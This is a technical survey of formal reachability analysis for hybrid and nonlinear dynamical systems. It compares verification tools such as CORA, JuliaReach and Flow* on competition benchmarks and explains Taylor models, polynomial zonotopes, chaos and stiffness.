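The gearbox has the fewest variables. Two gears move towards each other, and their teeth may collide and rebound before they mesh. Tools must show that the gears mesh within 0.2 seconds and that the total impact stays below a limit. The number of collisions depends on the starting position and ranges from none to several. A single set of states may also touch more than one guard at once.

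The short running times depend on a tiny initial set. In the first version, each of the two starting positions lies in a range 0.0002 wide. The original benchmark let one of them vary across the full width of a gear groove, but the competition reduced the range because the outcome depends strongly on the starting position. A tool could cover the full range by splitting it into small pieces and analyzing each one separately. Some of the difficulty comes from trajectories that actually diverge, since two nearby starting points can lead to different numbers of collisions.

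The powertrain has far more variables but is easier in other ways. It models a car's motor and a chain of rotating masses, with a small gap between two parts that normally touch. When the motor changes from braking to accelerating, the parts must cross this gap once and not separate again. The 51 starting values vary together along a line segment, so only one dimension is uncertain. Shortening the segment to 5% of its length cut CORA's time from 227 to 48 seconds, partly because CORA could then use time steps twice as long.

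### Jumps at known times

In the brake model, an electric motor presses the brake against a disc, and a controller measures the brake's position every ten-thousandth of a second. The model is easy despite its 1,001 jumps because they depend only on a clock. Without jitter, all states jump at the same moment, so the guard never splits a set. If every jump had two outcomes, there would be 2¹⁰⁰¹ cases.

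JuliaReach uses the method of Forets and colleagues, which uses the clock to determine which sets can jump, without geometric intersection. On a version of the model with one uncertain parameter and no jitter, it took about 9 seconds, compared with about 48,100 seconds for an earlier analysis with Flow*. The treatment of jumps explains only part of this speedup, because the earlier analysis did not exploit the model's linearity and treated the parameter as an extra state variable.

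Jitter reintroduces merging, even though it shifts each jump by at most a ten-millionth of a second. The method used by Forets and colleagues merges all the states that can jump within each jitter window into a single zonotope. Without jitter, cutting the time step from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ seconds reduced the width of their computed range for the final motor current tenfold, from 1.37 to 0.137. With jitter, the same cut reduced it only from 17.8 to 16.6. Some of the remaining width may be true spread rather than a result of merging.

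In 2026, adding uncertain parameters as well raised JuliaReach's run time to 17 seconds, even with the time horizon shortened to 0.08 seconds. The special treatment doesn't help with the gearbox either, where the time of a collision depends on the positions and speeds of the gears.

### Guards that involve few variables

The powertrain's guards involve only one of its variables. Bogomolov and colleagues extended their block decomposition to exploit this. At each time step, the new method computes the ranges of the variables that appear in the guards, and it computes the other variables only if those ranges touch a guard. In one run, it computed all the variables for 1,400 of 9,661 steps.

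The test system was a switching oscillator with two variables, connected to a chain of filters that smooth its output. The method took about eight and a half minutes on a version with 1,027 variables and at most five jumps, where only three variables appeared in the guards or the safety property. The better of two SpaceEx algorithms took almost two and a half hours with 259 variables and ran out of time with 515.

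The advantage shrinks as the guards involve more variables. In a 131-variable version, it disappeared when about 120 variables appeared in the guards. Treating blocks separately also loses precision at guards that link variables. For example, the guard x₁ = x₂ puts no limit on x₁ or x₂ alone, so the method has to combine the two first. This takes a lot of computation when a guard links many variables.

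### Replacing switches by uncertainty

In the platoon benchmark, vehicles follow a leader whose acceleration is unknown, and the radio link between them can fail. The model has one mode with communication and one without. Tools must show that three variables measuring the gaps never fall below a limit of −50, −42 or −30 metres (−30 is the strictest). If the link can fail and return at any time, there are infinitely many switching sequences, so no tool can analyse each one separately.

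Continuization removes the modes. Suppose the platoon obeys dx/dt = A₁x + B₁u with communication and dx/dt = A₂x + B₂u without it, where u is the leader's acceleration. The method replaces both equations with dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where A and B can vary over time within sets that contain both pairs of matrices. Every switching sequence is then one possible behaviour of a single continuous system, so the analysis doesn't have to intersect guards or merge pieces.

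The new system also allows matrices between the two original pairs. This adds little under arbitrary switching, because a platoon that switches back and forth very fast moves almost as if it had an average matrix. Most of the difficulty comes from computing tight sets for matrices that keep changing. For the −42 limit, CORA allowed up to 800 generators per variable, or 7,200 in total.

Huang and colleagues computed tighter sets than CORA on this model, in 9 seconds instead of 15. But they held the uncertain parameters constant over time, so their version does not cover a link that fails during the run.

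Continuization is less suitable when the switching times are known, because it includes many switching sequences that cannot happen. The competition tests the strict −30 limit only with the link failing and returning at fixed five-second intervals. Even with this fixed schedule, tightening the limit from −42 to −30 raised JuliaReach's time from 0.05 to 63 seconds, because it had to replace boxes with more precise shapes. Continuization by uncertain matrices also cannot represent jumps that change the state instantly, such as a gear tooth rebounding.

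To cover unlimited time, CORA computed the reachable set up to 50 seconds, enlarged it by 1%, and checked that the system later returned to the enlarged set. The same analysis then applies again.

### Spacecraft rendezvous

The rendezvous benchmark has four variables, for a spacecraft's position and velocity in a plane. One controller brings the spacecraft to within 100 metres of its target and another takes over from there. If the mission aborts, the engines stop and the spacecraft drifts, and it must not hit the target. In the linear version, the two starting coordinates each vary over 50 metres and the time horizon is 300 minutes. The results depend on when the abort can occur:

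| Abort time in minutes | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 11 s | 1.2 s |
| between 120 and 145 | 27 s | 1.8 s |
| 240 | 39 s | 108 s |
| between 235 and 240 | 67 s | no result |
| between 50 and 150 | 120 s | no result |
| between 0 and 240 | 239 s | no result |

The difficulty seems to depend on when the abort window falls as well as how wide it is. JuliaReach handled a window of 25 minutes but not a later one of five. An earlier analysis suggested that aborting is safe only until about minute 250, so a late abort probably leaves little room for over-approximation error. JuliaReach encloses the states in boxes. To verify an abort at exactly 240 minutes, it had to use a time step a quarter as long and keep more pieces separate.

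The nonlinear version uses the full equations for gravity. Geretti and colleagues report that when the abort could happen at any time between 120 and 150 minutes, CORA solved this version in 37 seconds, JuliaReach in 61 and DynIbex in 141. Ariadne did not finish because it produced a new group of trajectories for each possible abort time, could not merge them, and had too many to follow.

CORA took 37 seconds on the nonlinear model, close to its 27 seconds on the linear model with a similar abort window, but JuliaReach's time rose from 1.8 seconds to 61. The nonlinear model also differs in having uncertain initial velocities, a larger target and a shorter time horizon of 200 minutes. Its equations are almost linear because the spacecraft stays within about a kilometre of a target that orbits 42,164 kilometres from the Earth's centre. Ariadne's failure was therefore due to switching, not strong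 nonlinearity.

### Trajectories that barely touch a guard

The Lotka-Volterra benchmark models predators and prey with the equations dx/dt = 3x − 3xy and dy/dt = xy − y. Its trajectories circle the point (1, 1), and the guard is a circle of radius 0.161 around that point. The equations are the same inside and outside the guard, and a jump leaves x and y unchanged, so the only difficulty is working out which crossings occur.

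The trajectory from (1.3, 1) passes just outside the top of the circle and then cuts through the bottom, so it crosses the guard twice. In the initial set, x ranges from 1.288 to 1.312. Trajectories that start with x below about 1.289, less than a twentieth of this range, also enter the circle at the top, so they cross the guard four times. The tools have to find both cases within one period of 3.64 time units.

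When a trajectory is nearly tangent to the circle, a tiny change in its path greatly changes the crossing times. A straight path that cuts 0.001 deep into this circle stays inside it for a distance of 0.036, while one that cuts a tenth as deep stays inside for 0.011. Any over-approximation error can also make a set overlap the circle when the true trajectories miss it. A set that lies across the boundary can appear to enter and leave several times in a row, so the benchmark accepts an even number of extra crossings.

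All four set-based tools solved the problem. JuliaReach took 1.6 seconds, CORA 9.6, DynIbex 21 and Ariadne 81. The competition also requires the box around all the final states to have an area below 0.01. JuliaReach split the initial range into five pieces and produced a box with an area of 0.00009, while CORA's box had an area of 0.0089. KeYmaera X proved in 1.7 seconds that every trajectory stays on its own closed curve forever, but its arithmetic solvers could not determine whether the curves cross the circle.

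## How many nonlinear dimensions can Taylor models and polynomial sets handle?

The linear methods depend on the matrix exponential, which maps a whole set of states at once and keeps straight edges straight. Nonlinear equations have no such matrix, and most have no solution formula. The seven models in the 2026 nonlinear competition have between 2 and 15 variables governed by differential equations, compared with 125,000 in the largest linear model that CORA verified.

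### How nonlinear motion bends a set

Suppose dx/dt = 0 and dy/dt = x², and the system starts with y = 0 and x anywhere between −1 and 1. The initial set is a line segment. After one time unit y = x², so the segment has become a parabola. A linear system could have stretched, tilted or shifted the segment, but not bent it. Any convex set that contains the parabola also contains the points between its arms, such as (0, 1), which no trajectory reaches.

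A linear method can still enclose the parabola, but only loosely. The best linear approximation of x² near x = 0 is zero, so the approximate model leaves y at 0, and the tool has to add an error between 0 and 1 to y. From then on, it treats y as independent of x, even though x determines y completely.

This error grows with the square of the set's width. If x started between −0.1 and 0.1, the error would be at most 0.01. CORA's basic nonlinear method, conservative linearization, approximates the dynamics by a linear system at each step and treats the error as an unknown input. This works well on small sets, where the error is small. On large sets the error compounds, because it enlarges the set, and the larger set produces a larger error at the next step.

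### One step with a Taylor model

Taylor models, which Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed, can represent the curve. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. For the parabola, the polynomials x₀ for x and x₀²t for y are exact, so the remainder is zero.

Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, explain the method with the equation dx/dt = 1 + x². The state starts anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and the time step is 0.1. The first task is to find the polynomial, by a procedure called Picard iteration. It begins with the crude guess that the state stays at x₀. The rate of change would then be 1 + x₀², and integrating this over time gives a better guess, x₀ + t + x₀²t. Putting that guess into the equation, integrating again and dropping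 all terms above degree 4 gives

p(x₀, t) = x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3.

A further round changes nothing, so this is the polynomial.

The second task is to bound the error of p. The tool guesses a remainder, say [0, 0.001], and runs one more round of Picard iteration on p plus any error in that interval. The result differs from p partly because of the terms above degree 4, which add at most 0.00165. The guessed error also contributes, but x² and the integration together multiply it by at most about 2 × 0.63 × 0.1 = 0.126, since x stays close to or below 0.63. The total difference can reach 0.0018, which is outside the guessed interval, so the check fails.

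The tool then tries a wider guess, [0, 0.002]. The new total is at most 0.00165 + 0.00025 = 0.0019, and it cannot be negative because all the dropped terms are positive or zero. The result lies inside the guess, so Picard iteration maps every function in the band between p and p + 0.002 to a function in the same band. By Schauder's fixed-point theorem, it must leave some function in the band unchanged. Picard iteration leaves only the true solution unchanged, so the true solution lies in the band and the remainder is valid.

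The check works because the step is short. With a step of 1, the iteration would multiply the guessed error by more than 1, and no guess could pass.

At t = 0.1 the Taylor model is 0.1003 + 1.01x₀ + 0.1x₀², plus an error between 0 and 0.0019, so x lies between 0.1003 and 0.6323. The exact solution, tan(t + arctan x₀), ranges from 0.1003 to 0.6320. The Taylor model therefore overestimates the range by about 0.0003, and nearly all the growth in the interval's width, from 0.5 to 0.532, comes from the solutions actually spreading apart.

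The next step starts from the Taylor model itself rather than its range, which preserves each state's dependence on x₀. Substituting one polynomial into another raises the degree, so the tool drops the terms above the chosen degree and adds their range to the remainder.

The remainder is not expressed as a function of x₀. With several variables it is a box, so it is subject to the wrapping effect. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) warns that remainders can produce a large error when they pass through many Taylor models in a row.

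Bounding the polynomial also introduces error, because plain interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. For x − x² with x in [0, 1], it adds [0, 1] and [−1, 0] to get [−1, 1], but the true range is [0, 0.25].

### Flow*

Flow* builds its flowpipes this way. It can keep the remainders of the last 50 or 100 steps as symbols instead of merging them into a box, which slows their growth. Users choose the polynomial degree, the step size and a cutoff below which terms move into the remainder.

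At a guard, Flow* first uses domain contraction, which narrows the ranges of starting states and times by discarding those that cannot lead to the guard, instead of cutting the curved set itself. If this is too imprecise, Flow* encloses the set in a simpler shape, such as a zonotope, and intersects that with the guard. *Flow\*: An Analyzer for Non-linear Hybrid Systems* (2013) explains that the analysis covers a fixed time horizon and a fixed maximum number of jumps.

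*Flow\* 1.2* (Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám, 2015) tested how the tool scales on an electrical circuit with exponential terms, which could be extended one variable at a time. The paper considered more than four variables difficult for nonlinear tools that stored sets as boxes. Flow\* took 1.4 seconds with 2 variables, 73 seconds with 6 and 402 seconds with 12. A version with a switching input took 1,933 seconds with 12 variables. The paper gives neither the initial sets nor the time horizon for these runs, so the results show how running time grows but not how hard each problem was.

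### The number of terms

The main obstacle to more variables is the size of the polynomials. A polynomial of degree k in n variables has up to

C(n + k, k) = (n + k)! / (n! k!)

terms. That makes 120 terms for 7 variables and degree 3, and 1,820 for 12 variables and degree 4. For 100 variables and degree 4 it makes 4,598,126. Since each state variable needs its own polynomial, describing one set in 100 dimensions could take 460 million coefficients, or 3.7 gigabytes.

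The circuit results fit this pattern. When the number of variables rose from 6 to 12 with the degree fixed at 4, the number of possible terms grew about 8.7-fold and Flow*'s running time grew 5.5-fold. Flow* also discarded more small terms in the larger model. Chen and colleagues generally advise raising the degree rather than shortening the step, but they warn that high degrees may take too long above six variables.

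In this formula, n is the number of uncertain dimensions, not the number of state variables. If 100 state variables depend on three unknown starting values, a polynomial of degree 4 needs 35 terms per state variable.

### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA can use polynomial zonotopes for the same purpose. An ordinary zonotope multiplies each generator by its own factor α, and a polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of these factors. Multiplying the generator (1, 0) by α and (0, 1) by α² gives exactly the points (α, α²), which form the parabola from the first example.

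An earlier version of polynomial zonotopes stored a generator for every combination of factors up to the chosen degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, it stored 30,045,015 generators, even for a set that needed only one. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) introduced a version that stores only the combinations that occur.

Their one-variable example shows how shared factors tighten the computed range. The equation is dx/dt = −x + x², the initial set runs from −1 to 1, and the step is one time unit. The linear part contributes 0.368α and the quadratic part 0.632α². A polynomial zonotope uses the same α in both terms, so their sum lies between −0.054 and 1. An ordinary zonotope must replace α² with an independent number between 0 and 1, which gives a range from −0.368 to 1.

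Neither range is a finished enclosure, because the tool still has to allow for the change in x² during the step. The true reachable set goes down to −0.225, so without that allowance the narrower range would be wrong.

Like ordinary zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes need order reduction. Kochdumper and Althoff cap the number of generators at a fixed multiple of the state dimension and enclose the smallest ones in an ordinary zonotope, which loses their dependence on the shared factors. With this cap, every operation takes time polynomial in the dimension, but more of the set may be represented by the less precise ordinary zonotope.

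Kochdumper and Althoff tested a model of gene regulation with uncertain inputs but no switching. The computation took 6 seconds with 12 variables, 20 seconds with 24 and 122 seconds with 48, so doubling the dimension from 24 to 48 multiplied the time by about six. They plot the computed sets but report no widths and check no safety property, so the test gives better evidence about speed than about precision.

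### Why JuliaReach uses degree one

JuliaReach's developers avoid the growth in terms by choosing a low degree in the starting state, which their Taylor models set separately from the degree in time. In every nonlinear run whose settings Geretti and colleagues report for 2026, the degree in the starting state was 1 and the degree in time was between 3 and 9.

With 100 uncertain starting values and degree 4 in time, this takes 505 coefficients per state variable instead of millions. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar choice, but because graphics processors work best on arrays of fixed size and linear forms need only about n² numbers in total.

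The drawback is that at any one moment the polynomial part of the set has straight edges. It can stretch and tilt but not bend, so the remainder has to cover the curvature. In the worked example, the term 0.1x₀² contains a purely quadratic part. Measured from the middle of the initial range, this part varies by up to 0.1 × 0.25² = 0.00625, more than three times the remainder of 0.0019. If the initial range were ten times narrower, this variation would be a hundred times smaller.

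Degree one is therefore a good choice when the sets stay small or the dynamics bend them only slightly. A high degree in time still helps, because it allows longer steps.

### The cost of splitting

Splitting the initial set also keeps sets small. Halving it in every direction cuts the quadratic error of each piece to about a quarter, but produces 2ⁿ pieces for n uncertain dimensions. That is 128 pieces for 7 dimensions, 4,096 for 12 and about 10³⁰ for 100. Cutting each direction into ten gives 10 million pieces for 7 dimensions. Tools therefore split only when necessary, and only in the directions that matter most.

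Kochdumper and Althoff compared splitting sets with using a more precise set shape on an 11-variable version of the powertrain benchmark. The model is linear, but their way of handling the guards made it nonlinear. Ordinary zonotopes took 221 seconds and polynomial zonotopes limited to quadratic terms took 93 seconds, and both needed splitting. Sparse polynomial zonotopes succeeded in 15 seconds without splitting, although each of their steps takes more work.

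### Seven variables: Laub-Loomis

The Laub-Loomis benchmark shows how the size of the initial set affects each tool. It models a network of enzymes with seven variables, and its only nonlinear terms are products of two variables. Each variable can start anywhere within a distance W of a given value. The time horizon is 20 and there is no switching. Tools must show that x₄ stays below 4.5, or below 5 for the largest initial set.

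The table gives the 2026 running times and, for the tools that compute sets, the final width of the range for x₄:

| Tool | W = 0.01 | W = 0.05 | W = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 24 s, width 0.004 | 99 s, width 0.029 | 299 s, width 0.21 |
| CORA | 9.3 s, width 0.004 | 17 s, width 0.042 | 248 s, width 0.060 |
| DynIbex | 12 s, width 0.01 | 29 s, width 0.40 | 1,820 s, width 2.07 |
| JuliaReach | 1.1 s, width 0.003 | 0.7 s, width 0.019 | 0.9 s, width 0.031 |
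| KeYmaera X, first 0.1 time units only | 12.8 s | 12.8 s | 12.7 s |
| PRoTECT, unlimited time | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 4.4 s |

Increasing W from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the initial set's volume ten million times larger. CORA's developers used linearization for the two smaller sets but had to switch to polynomials for the largest, and CORA's run time rose from 17 to 248 seconds. DynIbex handled the two smaller sets whole but split the largest into 64 pieces, and its run time rose 63-fold.

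These increases come from over-approximation error. With W = 0.1, x₄ starts in a range 0.2 wide, and JuliaReach proved that the final range is at most 0.031 wide. The true range therefore shrinks to less than a sixth of its original width, while DynIbex's enclosure grows tenfold.

JuliaReach had the shortest times and narrowest final ranges of the set-based tools, although it used only degree one in the starting state. The shrinking probably helps, because it keeps the neglected curvature small. JuliaReach was slightly faster on the larger sets than on the smallest because its developers used a lower degree in time and a much looser error tolerance for the larger ones.

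### Five variables: the coupled van der Pol oscillators

The next benchmark has two fewer variables but was no easier for most tools. It couples two van der Pol oscillators, each with two variables that settle into a repeating cycle. The coupling strength b is constant but unknown, between 1 and 3, and counts as the fifth variable. x₁ and x₂ can start anywhere between 1.25 and 1.55, and y₁ and y₂ anywhere between 2.35 and 2.45. Tools must show that y₁ and y₂ stay below 2.75 for 7 time units.

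JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds, while CORA took 571 seconds and needed two kinds of manual help. Its developers split the initial set into 13 subsets because the unknown b made the system strongly nonlinear. They also placed two artificial guards across the path of the trajectories, without which the computed set would have grown uncontrollably. States spread out along the direction of motion reach a guard at different times but cross it on the same surface, so collecting them there flattens the set.

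DynIbex took 1,028 seconds. Its developers checked five sets in which one variable had an extreme value, rather than enclosing the whole initial set at once, and split these further wherever the proof failed, which led to 363 runs. The result depends on the assumption that these are the worst cases. Ariadne did not finish because it would have needed too many splits. Of the two deductive tools, PRoTECT found a barrier certificate in 338 seconds, valid up to a small numerical tolerance, and KeYmaera X handled only a simplified version of the problem.

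According to the text accompanying these results, CORA failed to finish, but the 2026 table and settings both describe a completed run. The sentence reporting the failure also appears in the previous year's report, by Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025).

In 2018, CORA needed only 2.3 seconds for the single oscillator with the same ranges for x and y and the same time horizon (Immler, Althoff and colleagues, nonlinear *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*). Three more uncertain dimensions thus raised CORA's time about 250-fold, even on a newer machine. But JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds on the coupled problem, so the problem is not inherently that hard. Geretti and colleagues do not explain the difference between the tools.

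### When a higher degree does not help

Raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial can make it less accurate. The function 1/(1 + x²) has the Taylor series 1 − x² + x⁴ − x⁶ + … around 0. At x = 0.5 the terms shrink quickly, but at x = 1.5 they grow without limit, even though the function is smooth everywhere on the real line. The series diverges at distances greater than 1 from the centre because the function becomes infinite at the complex points x = i and x = −i, which are both at distance 1.

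*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces the Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function over a whole interval instead of around one point. For 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the Taylor enclosure of degree 10 was 30 million times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide.

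The gain in complete reachability problems was much smaller. At degree 4, for a pendulum and two other oscillating systems, the largest initial sets the method could handle were 7% to 22% wider than with Taylor polynomials. They were up to 67% wider for one system with a neural-network controller. Errors in parts of the computation that both methods share limited the improvement. The proofs cover only a discrete-time version of each model, not its continuous motion.

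The two methods give identical results when the equations contain only sums and products, as in Laub-Loomis and the van der Pol oscillators. Chebyshev polynomials therefore allow wider initial sets for some equations, but they do not stop the number of terms from growing.

### The largest models

The number of variables in these benchmarks has grown little in nine years. *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report* (Chen, Althoff and Immler, 2017) describes the first nonlinear competition, whose models had 2, 7 and 12 variables. The largest was a quadrotor whose equations contain sines, cosines and tangents. Only its initial position and velocity were uncertain, six dimensions in all, and the time horizon was 5 seconds. Flow* analyzed it in 12 seconds in 2017 and in 5.9 seconds in 2018, when the final over-approximation error was below 0.0004.

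TERA, a newer Taylor-model tool written in Python (Iraky and Sogokon 2026, *TERA*), works at the same scale. It enclosed the reachable states of the Laub-Loomis model from a small initial set in 13 seconds, and it can also analyse the quadrotor. In 2018, Flow* needed 4.5 seconds for Laub-Loomis with W = 0.01. TERA is designed more to make such methods easier to extend, including to random disturbances, than to set performance records.

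The 2026 competition includes a ten-variable model of a car following a planned path in traffic. Five variables describe the planned path and start from known values, while the other five start within small ranges. Measurement errors and disturbances act on the car throughout. CORA verified this model in 152 seconds with linearization. JuliaReach took 32 seconds, down from 168 in 2025, but it treated the disturbances as unknown constants, which is an easier problem. The largest model in the category, a power grid with 15 differential and 27 algebraic equations, took CORA 299 seconds with a method that uses the grid's structure.

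These 2026 models all have fewer state variables than the 48-variable gene network of 2019. Progress since Flow*'s competition results is easier to see in speed and precision. For Laub-Loomis with W = 0.1, Flow* took 12.7 seconds in 2018 and JuliaReach took 0.9 seconds in 2026, on a faster machine. With W = 0.01, Flow*'s final error bound for x₄ was 0.010, while JuliaReach's entire range for x₄ is now 0.003 wide.

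## Why do chaos, stiffness and long time horizons break the bounds?

JuliaReach took less than a second on the seven-variable Laub-Loomis model, whose true reachable set shrinks. In a chaotic system, the true set grows exponentially, so a forecast can become useless within a few dozen time units even with only three variables. In a stiff system, the set may shrink, but the tool has to take tiny steps. Over a long time horizon, small errors can compound even when each step is accurate.

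### Chaos and the forecast horizon

The standard chaotic example is the Lorenz system, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a much simplified model of air flow in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = 28x − y − xz, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Its trajectories circle one point for a while, then cross over to circle another, at irregular intervals. Two trajectories that start close together eventually cross over at different times, and after that their positions are largely unrelated.

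The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast nearby trajectories separate. Parker and Goluskin (2025), in *Computation of attractor dimension and maximal sums of Lyapunov exponents*, define it using an infinitesimally small gap between two trajectories, represented by a vector v. This vector satisfies dv/dt = Jv, where the matrix J contains the partial derivatives of the equations at the trajectory's current position. The exponent is the long-run value of (1/t) ln|v(t)| when v starts with length 1 in the direction that grows fastest. If λ is positive, nearby trajectories move apart.

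A small initial uncertainty ε therefore grows to about εe^(λt). If the user can tolerate an uncertainty of R, the forecast is useful until εe^(λT) = R, which gives a horizon of

T ≈ ln(R/ε)/λ.

For typical Lorenz trajectories, λ is about 0.9. An uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches size 1 after ln(10¹⁰)/0.9 ≈ 25.6 time units, and each further decimal digit of precision adds about 2.6. An initial uncertainty of 10⁻³ gives a horizon of less than 8 time units, while a horizon of 100 would need an initial uncertainty of about 10⁻³⁹.

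This growth comes from the trajectories themselves spreading apart, so neither a better algorithm nor splitting the initial set can remove it. The growth stops only when the set has spread over the whole region the trajectories visit.

The value 0.9 is an average, and some trajectories are much less stable. In *Convex computation of maximal Lyapunov exponents*, Oeri and Goluskin (2022) computed an upper bound of 11.83 on the exponent of every Lorenz trajectory. The trajectory that stays at the origin, an unstable equilibrium, reaches this bound. If the initial set contains the origin, an uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ can grow to size 1 in under two time units.

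### When the starting point is exact

With a single known starting point there is no true spread, so only computational error limits the forecast. Kehlet and Logg (2013), in *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system*, studied this case from the point (1, 0, 0). Errors grew by a factor of about 10^(0.388T) over time T, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.89. The horizon in time units was therefore about 2.5 times the number of digits in the arithmetic, or about 40 for ordinary 16-digit arithmetic. Lorenz used six-digit arithmetic and published solutions up to time 60, but Kehlet and Logg estimated that they could not have been accurate beyond about 25.

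Kehlet and Logg used 420 digits to reach time 1,000, by which point the system amplifies an initial error about 10³⁸⁸ times. Shorter steps alone would not have been enough, because rounding errors accumulate faster with more steps. They checked the result by comparing methods of increasing order, which provides strong evidence but not a rigorous enclosure. According to *A comment on the arguments about the reliability and convergence* (2014), a different method, using Taylor series of order 400 and 800-digit data, also gives a reliable solution up to time 1,000.

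Their paper also shows how far a pessimistic bound can be from the true error growth. The textbook estimate assumes that errors always grow at the fastest rate found anywhere along the trajectory, about 33 per time unit. With 16 digits of precision, it gives a horizon of 1.1 time units instead of 40. A rigorous tool that bounded growth this crudely would fail long before chaos made the forecast impossible.

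In complexity terms, a chaotic trajectory with an exact starting point is not especially hard to compute, because the number of digits needed grows only in proportion to the horizon. *Computational complexity of solving polynomial differential equations over unbounded domains* (2014) presents an algorithm for differential equations built from sums and products, like Lorenz's. Its running time is polynomial in the accuracy and in the length of the solution curve, but exponential in the number of variables, because evaluating Taylor series in many variables takes so much computation. *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016) shows that the problems computers can solve in polynomial time are exactly those that such equations can solve with curves of polynomial length.

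More general equations can be much harder. *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete* (Kawamura, 2010) considers equations dx/dt = g(t, x) in which g is quick to compute and changes at a limited rate as x changes. Even with one variable and a time horizon of 1, computing the solution can be as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe some of these problems take more than polynomial time. Kawamura's construction stores a computer's memory in the digits of the solution, so that each digit affects only much lower ones. The functions g are built for this purpose, so the theorem does not show that the competition's models are hard.

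### Stiffness

A stiff system combines very fast and very slow processes. Under dx/dt = −1000x, any deviation from zero disappears within a few thousandths of a time unit. If another variable in the same system takes 40 time units to settle, the tool has to use steps short enough for x throughout that time, long after x has stopped changing.

In the Taylor-model check from the previous section, Picard iteration with a step of length h multiplies the guessed error by about 1000h. The check can succeed only if this factor is below 1, so h must be less than 0.001, and covering 40 time units takes more than 40,000 steps. The minus sign makes the actual errors shrink, but the check doesn't account for this because it only bounds their size.

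Ordinary simulation has a similar limit. Euler's method, the simplest, multiplies x by 1 − 1000h at each step of length h, so the result grows without bound once h exceeds 0.002. Implicit methods solve an equation for the state at the end of the step. The simplest divides x by 1 + 1000h, which is stable for any step length. However, a rigorous tool must also bound the error over the whole step, which can still force it to take short steps.

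The Robertson benchmark tests this on three concentrations:

dx/dt = −0.4x + βyz, dy/dt = 0.4x − βyz − γy², dz/dt = γy²

The substance y reacts away almost as soon as it forms. Just after the start, y approaches the level at which 0.4x and γy² balance. The rate of approach is about 2√(0.4γ), which is 40, 400 and 4,000 per time unit in the three settings, while x decays at a rate of at most 0.4.

The benchmark has no switching and no uncertain dimensions, and the time horizon is 40. In 2026 the computed width of the sum x + y + z, which is pure over-approximation error, had to be below 10⁻⁵ at the end. Geretti and colleagues report these results for the set-based tools:

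| Tool | β = 10², γ = 10³ | β = 10³, γ = 10⁵ | β = 10³, γ = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 111 s, 10,000 steps, width 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 450 s, 49,850 steps, width 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 594 s, 123,675 steps, width 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CORA | 151 s, 16,501 steps, width 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 239 s, 22,494 steps, width 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 310 s, 25,960 steps, width 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DynIbex | 831 s, 13,949 steps, width 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5,589 s, 114,836 steps, width 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 6,432 s, 147,066 steps, width 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
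| JuliaReach | 25 s, 33,430 steps, width 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 92 s, 170,575 steps, width 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 217 s, 320,181 steps, width 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

All four tools met the target, so stiffness made the problem slower to solve but not impossible. From the first setting to the last, the initial fast rate rose 100-fold, but CORA's running time only doubled and JuliaReach's rose about ninefold. CORA chose its step sizes automatically and needed 57% more steps. DynIbex was the slowest tool in every setting, although it used an implicit method.

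The step counts are not fully comparable. JuliaReach's final widths were hundreds to thousands of times smaller than required, so it probably took more steps than it needed. Ariadne took 10,000 steps in the first setting because its developers had set a maximum step of 0.004. The benchmark also starts from a single point, so it does not show how the tools would handle a stiff system with a large initial set.

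### How errors compound

Suppose each step adds a new error δ and multiplies the existing error by a factor a. After N steps, the total error is

δ(1 + a + a² + … + a^(N−1)).

With δ = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 steps, the total is 0.01 if a is exactly 1. If a is 1.001, the total is about 22. If a is 0.999, the total stays below 0.001 for any number of steps.

The factor a depends on the tool as well as the system. If the system shrinks the set by 0.1% per step but the tool widens it by 0.2% each time it encloses the set in a new shape, a is about 1.001. The computed set then grows exponentially while the true set shrinks. The wrapping effect is an extreme case of this.

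In nonlinear systems, larger sets also produce larger errors. Suppose a set of width w has width 0.999w + 0.01w² after one step. A set narrower than 0.1 then shrinks, but a wider one grows at an increasing rate. A tool that keeps its sets just below such a threshold can run for a long time, while a slightly less precise tool fails. This may be why DynIbex's range for x₄ widened on the largest Laub-Loomis set while JuliaReach's narrowed.

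Contracting systems, in which all trajectories approach one another, are an exception to the rule that longer horizons are harder. Their Lyapunov exponents are negative, so the horizon formula sets no limit, and old errors shrink as new ones arrive. If the tool is precise enough to preserve this shrinking, the reachable set eventually fits inside an earlier one, which extends the proof to unlimited time, as in the platoon benchmark. This works even under constant disturbances, although they keep the set from shrinking to a point.

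Systems that settle into a repeating cycle lie between contracting and chaotic ones. Trajectories approach the cycle, but differences in timing along it do not fade. If an unknown parameter makes the periods of two trajectories differ by 1%, they are half a cycle apart after 50 cycles. This is also true spread, but it grows linearly with time instead of exponentially.

### Bounds that hold for all time

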